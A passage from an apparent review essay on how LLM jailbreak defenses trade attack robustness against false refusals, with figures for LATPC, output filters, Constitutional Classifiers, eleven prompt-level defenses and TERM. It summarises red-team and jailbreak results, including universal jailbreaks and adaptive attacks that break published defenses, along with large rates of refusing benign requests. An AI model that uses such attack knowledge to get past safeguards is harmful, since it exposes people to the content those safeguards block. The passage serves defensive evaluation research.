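Calibration removed between 38% and 63% of the refusals that adversarial training had added. The attack still never succeeded on Gemma, and it succeeded much less often than before on Llama. On those two models, the removed refusals were therefore not needed to stop the attack. On Mistral, refusals fell by 38 points but the attack's success rate rose by almost 16, which is a more familiar trade-off. All three models still refused many more benign prompts than they had before training.

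On a fourth model, Qwen2-7B, the method gave little protection against the strongest attack, which succeeded 88.7% of the time before training and 79.2% afterwards. The success rate of a weaker attack fell more, from 54.7% to 34.0%. Refusals rose only from 28.5% to 29.7%, but this small increase is less impressive because the strongest attack still usually worked.

The evidence for robustness is also weaker than it appears in the table. The attack, called "Adaptive Attack", is an existing method that nobody had adapted to LATPC. Another standard attack succeeded on 40.3% of requests to the protected Gemma model. The choice of harmful requests mattered even more. Against the protected Llama model, "Adaptive Attack" succeeded on 13.8% of the requests in one list and 63% of those in another.

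An attacker who knew how LATPC worked might also be able to exploit its calibration. The calibration's classifier is trained only on harmless requests, to separate alarming ones from ordinary ones, so the calibration may shift the model's internal activity for harmful requests too. The published tests don't show how often such an attack would succeed. The prompts for training and testing the calibration also came from the same benchmark, so it may correct fewer refusals on other prompts.

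### Filters and their thresholds

A filter usually scores each request or reply on how likely it is to be harmful and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. The threshold sets the balance between missed attacks and false refusals, much as the weight on the robustness term in TRADES sets the balance between robustness and accuracy.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter with a threshold of 0.9 blocks 80% of attacks and 0.01% of benign requests. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises these rates to 95% and 0.1%, and lowering it again to 0.1 raises them to 99% and 2%. The first reduction blocks another 15 percentage points of attacks and adds 0.09 points of false refusals, while the second blocks only another 4 points of attacks and adds 1.9 points of false refusals. As in the TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, each further gain in robustness comes with a larger loss of accuracy on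 benign inputs.

Changing a filter's threshold is easier than changing the weight in TRADES because it doesn't require retraining. But for a given set of scores, a lower threshold can never reduce false refusals. To stop more attacks while refusing fewer benign requests, a developer needs a filter that scores requests more accurately.

People invited by Anthropic spent more than an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals of real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

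The 3,000 hours of human attacks and the 0.38-point increase in refusals describe different versions of the system, although people often quote them together. The human attackers tested the early version, which had a high refusal rate. The same paper's evidence for the improved version, including the fall in jailbreak success from 86% to below 5%, came from automated tests. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model in February 2025, four participants passed every level, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

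The 2026 successor, which Anthropic describes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, comes closer to a fair test. It evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it, so a reply that looks harmless in isolation is less likely to be missed. A first check that uses little computation covers all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, needed about one fortieth of the computation of a simpler design that evaluates whole exchanges, and held up well in more than 1,700 hours of human attacks.

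These results are the best evidence that a safeguard can resist determined people without refusing many requests overall, but they do not show that it can resist every attack. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) that an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack triggered many blocks during its search, so a company that monitors accounts might notice it. The strongest attack tested by Zhu and colleagues also got past Anthropic's filters almost every time. A filter that blocked it might have to refuse more benign requests, but nobody has published that comparison.

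An average refusal rate across all traffic can also hide much higher rates in particular fields, as it did for biomedical questions to Claude Fable 5.

### Eleven defenses on fixed prompts

Developers can also protect a model without training it or building a large filter, for example by adding safety instructions or asking the model to reconsider a request before answering. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defenses, most of this kind, on six open models. It measured how often each model accepted unsafe XSTest prompts and refused safe ones.

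Self-Defend, which makes the model examine a request before answering it, accepted the fewest unsafe prompts on five of the six models. It also caused some of the highest refusal rates. Each cell below gives the figure without the defense, then with it.

| Model | Unsafe prompts accepted | Safe prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% → 8.5% | 6.8% → 21.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% → 0% | 6.4% → 53.2% |
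| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% → 1.5% | 4.8% → 17.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% → 1.0% | 0.4% → 80.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.5% → 2.0% | 0.8% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% → 0.5% | 8.0% → 52.4% |

(The paper's text says that XSTest has 250 unsafe and 200 safe prompts. Its percentages fit the correct numbers, which are the other way round.)

On Mistral, Self-Defend stopped another 27% of unsafe prompts, but the model then refused four out of five safe ones. The refusals extended beyond prompts with alarming words. In a separate test with ordinary questions from real users, Mistral refused 67.7% with the defense and 2.0% without it. On Llama, Self-Defend reduced unsafe answers to a similar level, but the model refused far fewer safe prompts. The same defense can therefore lead to very different refusal rates in different models, which suggests that the level of safety alone does not determine how many benign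 requests a model has to refuse.

Some defenses increased refusals without making the models safer in this test. Retokenization, which splits a prompt's words into unusual pieces, raised DeepSeek's refusals of safe prompts from 6.8% to 18.3%. The model's acceptance of unsafe prompts also rose, from 18.1% to 33.2%, so a trade-off can't explain the result.

Another defense, PPL, blocks text that looks statistically unusual. It raised refusals of ordinary user questions from less than 3% to between 43% and 45% on every model, and reduced acceptance of unsafe prompts by at most 3.5 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair because PPL is meant to catch the strange strings of text that some attacks add, and the XSTest prompts contain none. Zhang and colleagues still recommend this type of defense as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, mainly because it requires little compute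 and preserves exam scores, but that advice is hard to reconcile with their own refusal figures.

The unsafe prompts in this study were fixed and undisguised, so the results don't measure robustness to adaptive attacks. They show that a defense can make a model refuse many benign requests and may add little safety.

### Low refusal rates that need stronger tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks and broke most of them over 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. As with the image defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, a low refusal rate is weak evidence against the trade-off if the defense's robustness disappears under a proper attack.

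Researchers continue to propose defenses that aim to resist attacks without refusing more benign requests. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no additional training, no separate safety model and no preset direction for pushing the model's internal activity. As the model writes, TERM compares how widely the model's attention is spread over the text with how widely it was spread while reading the prompt. If the spread stays unusually high, TERM weakens or reverses one layer's contribution to the answer.

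Dang and colleagues tested TERM against seven types of attack and report that it stopped an average of at least 97% of attacks on two of their three main models. They also report fewer refusals on XSTest and a similar benchmark, OKTest, than with any of seven rival defenses. The main comparison gave the protected and unprotected models identical prompts. This is a reasonable way to isolate TERM's effect, but it doesn't show how well TERM would stop an attacker who changes the prompts in response to the defense.

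The paper also includes a plot of how one Llama model represents different prompts internally. Some jailbreaks appear in the same regions as safe XSTest prompts, but the plot compresses thousands of dimensions into three, so prompts that look close together may be easy to separate in the full space. Dang and colleagues warn against reading too much into it.

### Attack success and false refusals compared

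In the table below, the figure before each arrow is without the safeguard and the figure after it is with the safeguard. Refusal rates are comparable only between rows that use the same benign test set, because the sets vary so much in difficulty. Even those rows may use different models.

| Safeguard | Type of attack | Attack success | False refusals | Benign test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 on Zephyr | Six standard attacks and undisguised requests | 100% → 77.5% | 1.2% → 66.4% | XSTest |
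| CAT, average of six models | The same | 98.3% → 84.2% | 1.9% → 44.1% | XSTest |
| MIXAT, average of six models | The same | 98.3% → 21.3% | 1.9% → 47.3% | XSTest |
| CAPO on Phi-3-mini | Best of three standard attacks | 40% → 0% | 2.5% → 10% | 40 plainly harmless requests |
| LATPC on Gemma-7B | Best of five standard attacks | 68.6% → 40.3% | 13.1% → 33.1% | 130 OR-Bench prompts |
| Constitutional Classifiers, improved version | Automated jailbreak tests | 86% → below 5% | Increase of 0.38 points | Real traffic |
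| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | More than 1,700 hours of human attacks | No comparable percentage | 0.05% with the filters | Real traffic |
| Self-Defend on Gemma-2-9B | Fixed, undisguised unsafe prompts | 11.1% → 0% | 6.4% → 53.2% | XSTest |
| TERM on two main models | Same prompts with and without the defense, from seven types of attack | 3% or less with the defense | Fewer than with seven rival defenses | XSTest and OKTest |
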